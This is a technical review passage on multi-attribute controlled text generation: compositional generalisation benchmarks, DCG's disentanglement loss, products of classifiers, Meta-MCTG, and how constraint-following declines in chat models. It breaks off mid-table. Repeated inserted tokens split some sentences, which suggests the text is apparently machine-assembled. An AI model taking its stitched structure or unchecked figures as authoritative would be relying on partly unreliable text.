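Copying from a seen combination can be hard to notice in an average score, because with four attributes, a seen combination that differs in one value already gets three right. Bing and Shao compared their predicted codes with a baseline that uses the code of the nearest seen combination. The predicted codes scored higher on every unseen split, but only by 2.6 to 9.5 points.

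Zhong and colleagues looked at the distances between the models' internal vectors for different combinations. This is only indirect evidence of whether models copy seen combinations, because two vectors can be close together and still produce different text. A direct test would record which combination each faulty output shows. If models copy, the errors should mostly show similar combinations that were seen, whereas if control only gets weaker, many should show combinations that are also unseen.

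### Soft prompts placed in a row

CatPrompt has one soft prompt for each attribute value and joins them to request a combination. Zeng and colleagues plotted the joined prompts for all 24 combinations of emotion and dialogue act in two dimensions and found that they almost collapsed into four points, one for each act. They concluded that the model attends only to the last attribute, the act, and can't distinguish the emotions.

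The plot alone is weak evidence. A two-dimensional plot of this kind keeps the directions in which the vectors differ most, so emotions could disappear from it because the act prompts differ more. CatPrompt also retained some control of emotion on unseen combinations, scoring 60.91% compared with 57.06% for a soft prompt with no attribute information. For acts, the scores were 36.75% and 30.36%.

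Zhong and colleagues' results for separate attributes would fit the idea if the tense prompt came last. On the ACD splits of YELP, CatPrompt's accuracy fell from 72.24% to 47.54% for sentiment, which is no better than chance, but only from 73.23% to 73.12% for tense. On Fyelp, sentiment and cuisine each fell by about 12 points and tense rose by one. But they don't say in which order they joined the prompts. They list tense last in their results for both datasets but first in their description of YELP.

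Testing the prompts in different orders would settle the question. If position matters, the attribute whose prompt comes last should always be the stable one. If tense is easier to control with this method, it should stay stable wherever its prompt is placed.

### Methods that combine attributes after training

Distribution-Lens represents texts as points in a space and trains a region for each value. To write a positive text about sport, it looks for a point where the "positive" and "sport" regions overlap and generates text from there.

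Zhong and colleagues explain why the method fails on unseen combinations. The regions for "positive" and "sport" overlap only if some training texts are both positive and about sport. In the Mixture split where all car reviews are positive and all others are negative, the plot after training showed four overlaps, one for each seen combination. The regions for "positive" and "film", an unseen combination, barely met. So although the method trains its attributes separately, it depends on examples that contain them together.

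The explanation fits three of the four datasets. When one combination was left out of training, accuracy on it was 46% on Amazon, 56% on YELP and 54% on Mixture, compared with about 88% on seen combinations. On Fyelp, accuracy fell only from 76.09% to 67.06%, even though no training text had all four requested values. Regions may still come close enough to be useful when many texts contain each pair of values.

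Lorandi and Belz tested sentiment and topic modules that had been trained separately, on different datasets. When they combined the modules in three models of 7 or 8 billion parameters, classifiers found both the requested sentiment and the requested topic in only about 21–27% of the texts. The same models reached 19–20% without any module, and random guessing would give 12.5%.

Combining modules was hardly better than using one. On Llama 3 8B, summing the outputs of the sentiment and topic modules gave 23.85%, while the sentiment module alone gave 25.66%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 26.76% and 26.44%. (These scores require both values to be right, so they aren't comparable with CompMCTG's averages.)

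The two modules also seem to interfere with each other. On one set of short prompts, Llama 3.1 8B with the summed modules got the sentiment right in 75.56% of texts and the topic right in 58.17% when the request named only one of them. If the modules had worked independently, both would have been right in about 44% of texts, but the actual figure was 34.40%. Lorandi and Belz trained no module on texts labelled with both attributes, so we can't tell from their results how much joint training would have helped. Adding such a module, trained on the same number of texts, would show how much of the drop comes from training the modules separately and how much from the general difficulty of meeting two requests.

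### Labels that go together in training

In the Mixture split above, a model could learn that "positive" means praise or that it means cars, because both meanings fit the training data equally well. A model that learns the second meaning will fail on new combinations even if it has not memorised the old ones.

On Fyelp, the gaps are larger on the ACD splits than on random halves. This supports this explanation, because ACD keeps pairs of values apart without changing the amount of training data.

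Comparing two of the YELP halves from the discussion of ACD would distinguish correlated labels from copying as the cause of the drop. With one digit each for sentiment, person and tense, the halves are {000, 011, 101, 110} and {000, 001, 110, 111}. In each half, every unseen combination differs from some seen one in a single value, so copying should reduce accuracy by about the same amount in both. But sentiment and person are unrelated in the first half and always match in the second. If correlation is the cause, accuracy for these two attributes should fall much further in the second half, and accuracy for tense should be largely unaffected.

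Bing and Shao found that adding an extra term for particular combinations to their codes brought no reliable gain on the full Fyelp data, where the labels are unrelated. The attributes of a restaurant review can apparently be handled more or less separately, which may be why joint training works fairly well there.

### Values that are hard to combine

Some attribute values conflict in meaning. A disgusted promise is hard to write, and DailyDialog has only 14 utterances that combine disgust with a commissive act. Recent methods try to deal with such conflicts directly. *C3TG*, for example, generates a text and then revises it repeatedly, penalizing clashes between attributes.

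Conflict between attributes can't explain most of the gaps in CompMCTG. A positive review of a Mexican restaurant in the past tense, for example, contains no contradiction. Conflict is a more plausible cause in DailyDialog. Training a model on equal numbers of examples of all 24 DailyDialog combinations would show which ones are hard even when they are familiar.

Controlling two attributes can also be harder than controlling one even when they don't conflict. Shin and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B written instructions for DailyDialog, without training it on attributes or combinations. When asked for one attribute at a time, the model scored 76.28% for emotion and 40.12% for dialogue acts. When asked for both, it scored 58.71% and 29.62%, and its grammar score fell from about 90 to 85. This kind of drop would also occur on familiar combinations, so it shouldn't count towards the compositional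 gap.

### When can classifiers be multiplied?

Controlling text with a separate classifier for each attribute seems to avoid the problem of unseen combinations. An emotion classifier and an act classifier, with ten outputs in total, cover all 24 combinations.

The method follows from Bayes' rule. If *h* is the dialogue history, *r* the reply, *a* the emotion and *b* the act, then

P(r | h, a, b) ∝ P(r | h) × P(a, b | r, h)

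The last term is the probability that the reply shows both values, which can be written as

P(a, b | r, h) = P(a | r, h) × P(b | a, r, h)

Now suppose that, for someone who has read the reply and the history, knowing the emotion gives no further information about the act. Then P(b | a, r, h) equals P(b | r, h), and

P(r | h, a, b) ∝ P(r | h) × P(a | r, h) × P(b | r, h)

This assumption still allows emotions and acts to be related in the data as a whole. If every reply made its emotion and act completely clear, both classifiers would return 0 or 1, and the product of their outputs would be exact.

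The assumption fails when a reply is ambiguous in two ways that depend on each other. Suppose half of all readers take "You're leaving already" as a surprised question and the other half as a sad statement. Each classifier is then split evenly:

| Combination | True probability | Product of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| (surprise, question) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (surprise, inform) | 0 | 0.25 |
| (sadness, question) | 0 | 0.25 |
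| (sadness, inform) | 0.5 | 0.25 |

If the request is (surprise, inform), the product gives this reply a fair chance, although nobody would read it that way.

Unfinished replies are more ambiguous still. Before the first word, and ignoring the conversation, the best guess at a reply's attributes is how often each value occurs in DailyDialog. Among emotional utterances, 10.5% express surprise and 18.1% are questions. Multiplying these shares gives an estimate of 1.9% for surprised questions, but the true share is 3.2%. For surprised directives, the estimate is 1.1% and the true share is 0.4%. The choice of the next word depends on the relative probabilities of the possible words, so these errors affect it only when they are proportionally larger for some words than for others.

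Even when the assumption holds, the classifiers may be inaccurate. A sentiment classifier trained on the Mixture split above could learn to score words about cars as positive, and would then push a positive film review towards cars. Classifiers can also be overconfident. Suppose the emotion classifier gives two candidate words 0.9 and 0.3, and the act classifier gives them 0.2 and 0.5. The products are 0.18 and 0.15, so the first word ranks higher. If the emotion probabilities should have been 0.7 and 0.4, the products would be 0.14 and 0.20, and the second word would rank higher.

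A similar problem arises when combining whole language models, each controlled for one attribute. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Palette of Language Models* that adding such models together linearly often doesn't account for the overlap between attributes and can lead to conflicts.

### Why the poor results of FUDGE and PPLM don't settle it

Neither the comparison with FUDGE nor the one with PPLM tested whether multiplying classifiers works, so the low scores of these methods aren't evidence against it. For DailyDialog-CG, Zeng and colleagues gave each method a single joint classifier that predicts the combination of emotion and act. PPLM's classifier couldn't handle unseen combinations, so they trained it on the test data as well. PPLM's scores of 51.57% for emotion and 33.60% for acts therefore come from a classifier trained on the combinations that were supposed to be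 unseen.

Zhong and colleagues also used joint classifiers, with one output for each combination. If a combination is missing from training, its output is trained only on negative examples, so it learns to give every text a low probability. This fits well with FUDGE's results on YELP, where leaving out one combination reduced accuracy from 93.59% to 55.25% for person and from 83.55% to 52.64% for tense. A method with a separate classifier for each attribute wouldn't have an output that lacks positive examples.

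Bing and Shao used separate classifiers in one of their methods, classifier inversion, which searches for a code that satisfies all of them. The method failed on seen combinations too, so the independence assumption can't explain its chance-level results. The search found codes more than three times as far from the centre of the training codes as the code of a typical real text, and the generator had never learned to write from such codes. Penalizing codes far from the training codes raised accuracy on seen combinations from 41.47% to 52.91% with LLaMA-3.2 1B.

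Classifier methods can also be slow. FUDGE has to evaluate the text with each candidate for the next word, and in Zeng and colleagues' tests it generated text about 240 times more slowly than a model with a soft prompt. Newer methods reduce this slowdown. Director, for instance, gives the language model a second output that scores every possible next word at once.

### Changing the weights from word to word

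ECO, the decoding method of Shin and colleagues, multiplies separate classifiers and raises each probability to the power

α = 1 + 1/(1 + e)

where *e* is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread over the candidate words. If one word is the clear favourite, *e* is close to 0 and α close to 2. If *e* is 3, α is 1.25. The language model and each classifier get their own α, so whichever has the clearest preference at that point gains influence. A further constant sets the overall strength of the classifiers.

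They added ECO to FUDGE, Director and DASC, a method that represents words by their attributes to save computation. These are the accuracies on DailyDialog:

| | FUDGE | Director | DASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion, requested alone | 76.98% | 79.94% | 74.65% |
| Emotion, requested with act | 66.17% | 80.48% | 75.19% |
| The same with ECO | 66.41% | 81.18% | 77.22% |
| Act, requested alone | 41.07% | 70.96% | 42.59% |
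| Act, requested with emotion | 44.17% | 60.65% | 51.17% |
| The same with ECO | 45.57% | 61.20% | 54.12% |

ECO raised every score for joint requests by 0.2 to 3 points. The effect of adding a second request is less clear. When emotion was added, Director's act accuracy fell by ten points, but DASC's rose by nearly nine. Shin and colleagues suspect that such increases occur because the two-attribute tests use a lower grammar target, which gives the classifiers more influence.

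These results don't measure compositional generalisation. Shin and colleagues used an ordinary split of DailyDialog with 13,681 training examples and don't mention leaving out any combinations, so Director's 81.18% for emotion can't be compared with CTRL's 67.34% on unseen combinations. To test the independence assumption, researchers could train separate emotion and act classifiers on the 18 seen combinations of DailyDialog-CG, use their product to generate replies for the other six, and compare the results with those from a joint classifier trained on all 24. If the joint classifier did much better on those six, the separate classifiers would be missing something about how emotions and acts combine.

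## Training objectives meant to carry over to unseen combinations

Most controlled models learn by predicting the next word of labelled texts, which does little to prepare them for new combinations. A model can often infer from the conversation alone how a reply will sound, so it can predict the reply well without using the labels. The training texts also never require it to recombine attribute values. DCG adds a loss that penalises ignoring the labels. A later method, Meta-MCTG, simulates new combinations during training.

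### How DCG turns labels into soft prompts

Zeng and colleagues built DCG on the same DialoGPT model as CTRL, but they left the model's own weights unchanged. A request for a happy question goes through four steps:

1. DCG looks up the words "happiness" and "question" in DialoGPT's table of word vectors.
2. A small neural network transforms these vectors. The same network handles every value of every attribute.
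3. DCG adds a *task prompt*, a set of trained vectors that is the same for every request.
4. All these vectors go in front of the dialogue history, and DialoGPT writes the reply.

On DailyDialog-CG, the whole prompt has 50 vectors, six for the labels and 44 for the task. On ConvAI2-CG, it has 150, 100 of them for the persona sentences. Training changes only the small network and the task prompt, which together have about 0.66 million parameters, or 0.56% of DialoGPT's size. The parameter count is the same for ten labels as for thousands of persona sentences, because a new value needs no parameters of its own.

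The shared network is the main reason to expect success on new combinations, because it processes "question" the same way whichever emotion comes with it. Each attribute value also starts from a word vector that already carries some of its meaning.

The task prompt mostly improves text quality. Removing it lowered BLEU sharply and reduced emotion accuracy on unseen combinations from 70.66% to 66.80%, though act accuracy rose. Adding a task prompt to CTRL raised its BLEU-1 from 24.76 to 25.88.

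### The disentanglement loss

For each training example, Zeng and colleagues construct several pseudo combinations, which differ from the true one in at least one value. They then compare how likely the human reply is under the true labels and under the wrong ones:

L_D = −log [ P(r | d, c) / (P(r | d, c) + Σ P(r | d, c′)) ]

Here *r* is the reply, *d* the dialogue history and *c* the true combination. The sum runs over the pseudo combinations c′, with eight per example on DailyDialog-CG and six on ConvAI2-CG.

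Suppose the reply has a probability of 0.004 under the true combination, and 0.003 and 0.001 under two pseudo combinations. The loss is −ln(0.004/0.008), or 0.69. If training changes these probabilities to 0.006, 0.001 and 0.001, the loss falls to −ln(0.006/0.008), or 0.29. Real replies of a dozen words are far less probable, but the loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities.

A model that ignores its labels gives the reply the same probability under every combination. With eight pseudo combinations, its loss is ln 9, or 2.20, however well it predicts the reply. The loss can fall below that only if the labels affect the probability. Since some pseudo combinations differ from the true one in a single value, each value has to affect the probability.

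Because only ratios matter, the loss can also fall for the wrong reason. Probabilities of 0.002, 0.0003 and 0.0003 give a loss of 0.26, the lowest yet, although the human reply is now half as likely as at the start. Zeng and colleagues therefore combine L_D with the ordinary language-model loss, L_PLM, which is the negative logarithm of the text's probability:

L = αL_D + (1 − α)L_PLM

They set α to 0.1 for DailyDialog-CG and 0.03 for ConvAI2-CG. With α = 0.1, and counting only the reply in L_PLM, the three cases come out as follows:

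| True combination | Pseudo combinations | L_D | L_PLM | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.003 and 0.001 | 0.69 | 5.52 | 5.04 |
| 0.006 | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.29 | 5.12 | 4.63 |
| 0.002 | 0.0003 and 0.0003 | 0.26 | 6.21 | 5.62 |

The third case now has the highest total.

The loss treats every pseudo combination as wrong, even if it suits the reply. "Wow! You really went all out with it! Did you make any coffee?" could be read as a surprised question as well as a happy one, but training still lowers its probability under (surprise, question). This probably pushes DCG towards replies whose emotion is unmistakable.

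### What the loss contributes

To see what each part of DCG adds, we can compare versions of it on unseen combinations.

| | Emotion accuracy | Act accuracy | Persona (MAE) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task prompt only | 57.06% | 30.36% | 24.56 |
| Task prompt and labels | 60.41% | 38.07% | 28.53 |
| The same with the disentanglement loss (DCG) | 70.66% | 38.98% | 30.42 |
| CTRL | 67.34% | 33.50% | 26.12 |

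The loss adds ten points for emotion but less than one for acts. Without it, DCG controls emotion worse than CTRL does, and even worse than a model fine-tuned without control codes (62.74%). For acts and personas, most of DCG's lead over CTRL comes from its prompts rather than the loss.

The loss had a broader effect on human ratings. On a scale from 1 to 3, it raised the average rating from 1.70 to 2.35 for emotion, from 2.30 to 2.85 for acts and from 1.61 to 2.17 for personas. But only replies with explicit attribute words can get the top rating, and the loss favours such replies, so the ratings may overstate how much better DCG meets the requests.

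These comparisons also don't show whether the loss helps with recombination in particular, because Zeng and colleagues report results without the loss only for unseen combinations. If the loss also raised emotion accuracy on seen combinations by ten points, it would improve control in general and leave the compositional gap unchanged.

They measured the gap only for the complete DCG, which lost 0.41 points for emotion and 0.11 for acts, far less than CTRL. On seen combinations, though, CTRL was slightly better at emotion (71.27% against 71.07%) and clearly better at acts (43.15% against 39.09%). DCG's smaller loss for acts is partly due to its lower starting score.

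In the side experiment that trained on four persona sentences and tested on five, DCG scored 31.18 on MAE and CTRL scored 26.38. Both scores are slightly higher than in the main experiment, so the fifth sentence apparently didn't hurt either model's performance much. DCG's lead is also similar, at 4.8 points compared with 4.3. The experiment confirms that DCG controls personas better than CTRL, but gives little reason to think it handles a change in the number of attributes better.

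### Why DCG's gap is tiny in one test and large in another

Zhong and colleagues later included DCG in CompMCTG, with GPT-2 Medium in place of DialoGPT. On Fyelp's Few-Shot splits its relative gap was 25.91%, nearly twice CTRL's 13.95%. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the same benchmark also contains splits on which DCG does better than CTRL:

| Dataset | Combinations in training | CTRL's relative gap | DCG's relative gap |
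|---|---|---|---|
| Fyelp, Hold-Out | 39 of 40 | 1.64% | 0.15% |
| Fyelp, ACD | 20 of 40 | 5.65% | 1.97% |
| Fyelp, Few-Shot | 5 of 40 | 13.95% | 25.91% |
| YELP, ACD | 4 of 8 | 12.73% | 6.09% |
| YELP, Few-Shot | 2 of 8 | 25.02% | 29.57% |
| Amazon, Few-Shot | 6 of 12 | 9.13% | 18.86% |
| Mixture, Few-Shot | 4 of 8 | 12.19% | 25.58% |

The share of combinations in training can't be the whole explanation. Training covers half of the combinations in both YELP's ACD splits and Mixture's Few-Shot splits, yet DCG beats CTRL on one and loses badly on the other. In all the Few-Shot splits, one attribute determines the others. Each cuisine in Fyelp, for example, occurs in only one training combination, so the cuisine alone determines the sentiment, gender and tense. In DailyDialog-CG, by contrast, most values appear with varied values of the other attributes across the 18 training combinations.

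The separate attributes show where DCG fails. These are the accuracies on Fyelp's Few-Shot splits:

| | Sentiment | Gender | Cuisine | Tense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTRL, seen | 84.06% | 70.03% | 54.71% | 69.11% |
| CTRL, unseen | 82.37% | 48.35% | 55.75% | 52.70% |
| DCG, seen | 89.00% | 68.26% | 50.37% | 65.63% |
| DCG, unseen | 57.34% | 49.02% | 41.68% | 54.42% |

Control of gender and tense drops for both methods, slightly more for CTRL than for DCG. The difference between their average gaps comes almost entirely from sentiment, where control drops by 32 points for DCG and by less than two for CTRL.

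In Mixture's Few-Shot splits, each topic has one sentiment in training and the opposite one in the test. DCG's topic accuracy on unseen combinations was 83.83%, but its sentiment accuracy was 40.34%, below the 50% expected by chance, so it must often have written the sentiment that the topic had in training. CTRL's sentiment accuracy was 61.21%.

The contrastive loss may contribute to this failure but is unlikely to be the only cause. CatPrompt has no such loss, yet its average gap in Few-Shot is about 26%, compared with 25% for DCG and 15% for CTRL. Fixed weights could also be part of the problem, since CatPrompt and DCG both leave the language model's weights fixed, whereas CTRL trains all of them. Running DCG without the contrastive loss on the Few-Shot splits would help separate the two explanations.

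When Zeng and colleagues cut the training data of DailyDialog-CG to 5,000, 1,000 and 500 randomly chosen examples, DCG outperformed CTRL at all three sizes. Random samples of these sizes still include many of the 18 combinations, so the experiment tested the effect of having less data rather than fewer combinations. *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?* (2026), a study of image generators, found that performance on held-out combinations depended more on the number of distinct combinations in training than on the size of the dataset. If this also holds for text, 1,000 labelled replies would be better spread over many combinations than concentrated in a few.

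### What the loss separates

The disentanglement loss requires a reply to be less likely under the wrong combination of emotion and act than under the right one. Despite its name, it does not require the model to represent the two attributes independently, because the formula contains only whole combinations. In principle, a model could satisfy it with a separate rule for each of the 18 training combinations, and those rules would be useless for the other six.

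Zeng and colleagues support DCG's name with a two-dimensional plot of its prompts. In the plot, changing the emotion moves the prompt by the same step regardless of the act it is paired with, even when one of the combinations is unseen. They take this as evidence that DCG transfers what it learned from seen combinations.

However, DCG's design guarantees this pattern. The small network has the same number of parameters for six label vectors as for a hundred, so it must transform each word separately. The vectors for "question" are then identical in every combination, and changing the emotion changes only the emotion part of the prompt. An untrained DCG would show the same regular steps. The loss does change the distances in the plot, since without it some combinations with no value in common lie close together.

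A better test would be to request all four acts for the same conversation and emotion, then check whether the emotion accuracy of the replies stays constant. If DCG controls the attributes independently, changing the requested act should not change the emotion of the reply.

#### The same loss under another name

Qian, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Controllable Natural Language Generation with Contrastive Prefixes*, had already used a loss of this form. They steer GPT-2 with prefixes, which are trained vectors like soft prompts but act on every layer of the model instead of only its input. Each value has its own prefix. In earlier work researchers trained every prefix separately, so the prefix for "positive" learned only from positive texts. Qian and colleagues train the prefixes of an attribute together and add the loss

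L_d = −log [ P(x | y) / Σ P(x | y′) ]

where *x* is a text, *y* its true value and the sum runs over all values of the attribute. By Bayes' rule, the fraction is the probability that *x* has the value *y* if all values are equally common. The loss therefore trains the model to be a good classifier of its own training texts. DCG's loss does the same for combinations.

Qian and colleagues call the loss "discriminative" and say that disentangling attributes is not a focus of their work. They explain the loss as a way to teach a prefix what to avoid as well as what to write. It was most important for making text less toxic, a task that consists entirely of avoiding certain words. It also helped a lot with a set of 14 topics, probably because each prefix has to capture what distinguishes its topic from the other 13.

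These tests used one attribute at a time, so the loss can improve control even when there is nothing to recombine. *Focused Prefix Tuning for Controllable Text Generation* (2023) found the same in a separate comparison, where contrastive training raised the sentiment score from 71.94 to 78.73 and the topic score from 84.75 to 85.75. Some of DCG's ten-point gain for emotion probably comes from this general benefit.

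On CompMCTG, contrastive prefixes behave much like DCG. Their average accuracy on unseen combinations is the highest in Hold-Out (80.36%, compared with 76.66% for DCG and 75.09% for CTRL), but in Few-Shot it falls to 57.56%, below CTRL's 65.94%.

#### Can a held-out combination be a pseudo combination?

Zeng and colleagues describe the pseudo combinations as "unseen" and say that adding them to training improves generalisation. They state only one condition, that at least one value differs from the true combination. They don't say that they excluded the six test combinations of DailyDialog-CG.

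If they drew the eight pseudo combinations at random from the other 23, an average of two would be test combinations, and 95% of draws would include at least one. The overlap is harder to avoid in CompMCTG, where Zhong and colleagues used seven pseudo combinations. YELP has only eight combinations in total, so seven different pseudo combinations must include every held-out one.

This wouldn't reveal any test replies, because a held-out combination would appear only as a wrong label for some other text. Developers could do the same in practice, since they know which values exist. But it would make the comparison with CTRL less fair, because CTRL never gets these combinations as input during training.

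This might not help DCG. A held-out combination would only ever appear as a wrong answer, so the model might learn that no text suits it. Classifiers with one output per combination had the same problem with FUDGE. The effect should be strongest where few combinations are seen. With random draws, about two of the eight pseudo combinations are held out on DailyDialog-CG, compared with six of the seven on the Few-Shot splits of Fyelp and YELP. This could be another reason DCG does so badly in Few-Shot, though nobody has tested it.

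Excluding the held-out combinations wouldn't solve the problem in Few-Shot either. On YELP, only one pseudo combination would remain for each text. If the two training combinations are (positive, singular, past) and (negative, plural, present), the model needs only one of the three attributes to tell them apart, so the loss could fall almost to zero even if it doesn't use the other two.

Training DCG twice on DailyDialog-CG, once with pseudo combinations drawn from all 24 attribute combinations and once with only the 18 seen ones, would show how much this choice affects the results.

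### Do separate representations help with new combinations?

In theory, these training objectives should carry over to unseen combinations. If a model represents a happy question as "happy" plus "question", any new combination is a new sum. But even a model with a separate part for each attribute can learn the wrong thing in those parts if the labels occur together in training.

Bing and Shao come closest to a direct test on text. During training, they add a term that discourages overlap between the parts of their codes that stand for different attributes. With GPT-2 Medium, their method did worse than CTRL, which does not explicitly separate attributes, both on Fyelp's ACD splits and in Hold-Out. In Hold-Out, their method reached 61.50% on one unseen combination, while CTRL averages 68.29% over all 40. Explicit separation is therefore not enough to beat simple control codes at the same model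 size. But the two methods differ in many other ways, so a fair test would compare Bing and Shao's model with and without the added term.

They also fitted a model that treats each code as a sum of one contribution per attribute. It explained only 31.7–47.6% of the variation in the codes. Bing and Shao attribute most of the rest to differences between individual texts, rather than to attributes that are still entangled. For example, two positive reviews of the same kind of restaurant still differ in many ways unrelated to the labels. In the GPT-2 Medium codes, the typical spread within a combination was 0.43, compared with 0.33 between the averages of different combinations.

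Removing the variation within combinations clearly improved accuracy. On the unseen half of the ACD split, accuracy was 12.8 points higher with a predicted average code than with the code of a single real text that had the requested values. Averaging the codes of 256 real texts worked about as well as the prediction. On seen combinations, a more elaborate method that kept the variation did 10.5 to 11.8 points worse than the predicted average. On this evidence, isolating what the texts in a combination share matters more than the exact form of the representation.

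Research on images suggests that other factors matter. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes a generator that should have drawn a big blue triangle, a new combination, but drew a big red one, probably because that was the closest combination in its training data. The paper compares a model trained to produce continuous values with MaskGIT, which predicts discrete codes. The continuous model was consistently better on new combinations. Language models predict discrete words, so they are more like MaskGIT in this respect, but nobody knows whether the result applies to them.

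Incomplete labels also hurt performance on new combinations. MaskGIT scored 52.4% on the easier new combinations when the labels listed every property, but only 19.9% when it was trained on descriptions that left some out. On combinations from training, its score hardly changed (85.6% and 85.2%). This suggests that missing labels in a text dataset could weaken a model's control over new combinations without affecting its results on familiar ones.

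### Meta-MCTG: practising recombination

Zhong and colleagues' own remedy, Meta-MCTG, makes recombination part of training. It borrows from meta-learning, in which a model trains on small simulated tasks so that it later adapts better to new ones. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch B from the training data, for example texts labelled (positive, sport, past) and (negative, film, present).
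2. Take a trial step on this batch. If θ stands for the trainable weights, L for the loss and η for the learning rate, the trial weights are θ₁ = θ − η∇L(θ; B).
3. Draw a second batch B′ from the training data, with different combinations of the same values, such as (positive, film, past) and (negative, sport, present). Calculate its loss with the trial weights.
4. Go back to the original weights and update them using both losses:

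L_total = L(θ; B) + λL(θ₁; B′)

The number λ sets the influence of the second batch. L is the underlying method's own loss, so Meta-MCTG works with CTRL, contrastive prefixes and DCG.

Suppose the model has begun to treat "positive" as a cue for words about sport. This fits the first batch, where the only positive text is about sport. It fails on the second batch, where the positive text is about a film, so the update counts against it. For small steps this effect has a simple form:

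L(θ₁; B′) ≈ L(θ; B′) − η ∇L(θ; B) · ∇L(θ; B′)

The last product is large when both batches would change the weights in the same direction, so training favours weights where learning from one set of combinations also helps with the other.

The second batch contains only seen combinations, and unlike DCG's pseudo combinations, they come with real texts that show the requested values.

#### Results

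The table shows how much Meta-MCTG changed accuracy on unseen combinations, in percentage points:

| | CTRL | Contrastive prefixes | DCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fyelp, Hold-Out | +0.40 | +0.25 | −0.03 |
| Fyelp, ACD | +0.46 | +0.13 | +0.13 |
| Amazon, Hold-Out | +0.89 | +0.11 | +0.60 |
| YELP, Hold-Out | +1.83 | +1.27 | +0.54 |
| YELP, ACD | +3.64 | +1.56 | +0.16 |
| Mixture, Hold-Out | +1.01 | +1.20 | +2.83 |

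Accuracy rose in 17 of 18 cases. Most gains were small, with a median of 0.57 points. The largest was 3.64 points, for CTRL on YELP's ACD splits, where the relative gap fell from 12.73% to 9.1%.

The gains seem specific to unseen combinations. They averaged 0.94 points on unseen combinations but only 0.12 on seen ones, whereas a method that simply trained the models better should have helped both.

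However, Meta-MCTG processes two batches per update, and Zhong and colleagues don't mention giving the ordinary methods the same amount of computation. They also tried several values of λ and refined the choice "based on the results", but don't say whether those results came from the unseen combinations. If so, some of the smallest gains could come from picking the best of several runs. In most cases they chose λ = 0.01, which gives the second batch little weight.

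The relative gap grew in four cases. On Fyelp's ACD splits, it went from −0.84% to 0.2% for contrastive prefixes and from 1.97% to 2.1% for DCG. DCG's gap also rose from 0.15% to 0.21% on Fyelp's Hold-Out splits and from 5.49% to 5.82% on YELP's ACD splits. (The benchmark's detailed results list 6.09% for plain DCG on the YELP splits, which would make the last case a decrease.) In three of the four cases, accuracy rose on unseen combinations but rose more on seen ones, so a user would prefer the new model despite its larger gap.

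#### Why it can't run in Few-Shot

Meta-MCTG requires seen combinations whose values all appear in other seen combinations, but the Few-Shot splits have none. In Fyelp's five training combinations, for example, each cuisine occurs only once, so if the first batch includes Mexican food, it must include the only combination that has it. That combination then can't appear in the second batch, which may contain only combinations missing from the first.

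Other splits restrict the method too. In the YELP half with the combinations 000, 001, 010 and 100, only 000 can be formed by recombining others, such as 001 and 010, because each of the other three has a value that occurs nowhere else in the half.

On Amazon and Mixture, the ACD splits are the same as the Few-Shot ones, so the table has only Hold-Out results for these two datasets. Meta-MCTG has therefore not been tested on the splits with the largest gaps. In Few-Shot, more varied data would probably help more than a new objective. Even one extra text with a familiar cuisine and a different sentiment would show that cuisine and sentiment can vary independently.

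### Training larger models

Recent training methods for larger models have similar aims, but their tests provide little evidence about held-out combinations. One approach is to create the variety missing from the data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Lightweight Multi Aspect Controlled Text Generation Solution For Large Language Models*, started from three separate datasets labelled for sentiment, topic and toxicity. A model trained on these alone learns to associate the attributes with their sources. For example, all the texts with sentiment labels are film reviews.

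GPT-3.5 expanded the data in three ways. It labelled texts for attributes from the other datasets, replaced broad labels with finer ones ("disappointed" instead of "negative") and rewrote texts to show a new value, such as a news item with a positive tone. Qwen-2.5-3B met all three requests in 47.57% of its texts when trained on the expanded data, compared with 22.14% when trained on the original data. Rewriting mattered most, as the figure was 29.67% without it.

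Each training instruction named a single attribute, while the test asked for three at once, so every requested combination was new to the model. The paper has no results for combinations that the model trained on, so we can't calculate the gap between seen and unseen combinations.

The attributes in the generated texts also became less correlated. Mutual information, which is zero when attributes are independent, fell from 0.508 to 0.280 for the three attributes together. However, the joint score rose mostly because control of topic and toxicity improved, which outweighed a 21-point fall in sentiment accuracy. Accuracy with the expanded data was 77.75% for sentiment, 71.11% for topic and 82.75% for toxicity. If errors were independent, all three would be right in 45.8% of texts, close to the actual 47.57%. The same calculation for the original data gives 21.3%, close to the actual 22.14%.

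*Towards Lightweight, Adaptive and Attribute-Aware Multi-Aspect Controllable Text Generation* changes the training objective instead, for models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. It adds several small trainable modules to a fixed model and uses three extra losses on the model's internal vectors:

- One pulls the vectors of texts with the same value together.
- Another pushes the averages of different values, such as "joy" and "anger", at least a set distance apart.
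- The last pulls the averages of whole attributes, such as sentiment and topic, towards each other.

Only the losses on values are meant to separate regions. The loss on attributes brings sentiment and topic closer so that their regions overlap, a condition Distribution-Lens did not meet for unseen combinations.

On requests for both sentiment and topic, the method raised the accuracy of Qwen2-7B-Instruct from 62.4% to 77.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning of all weights reached 75.6%, so the extra losses and modules account for only a small part of the gain. With Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, the method scored 73.2%, while a simpler method that trains one set of small modules scored 74.8%. The training data included about 10,000 examples of requests for both attributes, and the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for combinations missing from that data.

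Researchers could fill this gap fairly easily by removing all examples of some combinations from the 10,000, retraining the same models and comparing the results on those combinations. Adding DCG's loss or Meta-MCTG to the comparison would show whether either still helps a model that could follow such requests before training.

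## Combining instructions and learned control tokens in instruction-tuned models

The simplest way to control several attributes of a chat model's output is to list the requirements in the prompt, but models miss more of them as the list gets longer.

### How compliance falls as the list grows

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) tested 15 models on prompts with one to twelve constraints. The constraints came from 36 types that a program can check, such as avoiding a letter, writing exactly three paragraphs or including certain words. On average, the models met a single constraint 70.7% of the time. With eight, they met each constraint about 41% of the time, but only 5.7% of responses met all eight. The best model, GPT-5.5, fell below 50% at seven constraints, and 12 of the 15 did so at three or fewer.

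These limits depend heavily on the type of constraint. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, asked for short essays that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules covered length, paragraphs, exclamation marks and the opening and closing words. The rest named words to include or avoid. This is the share of essays that broke no rule:

| Number of rules | 10 | 20 | 40 | 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
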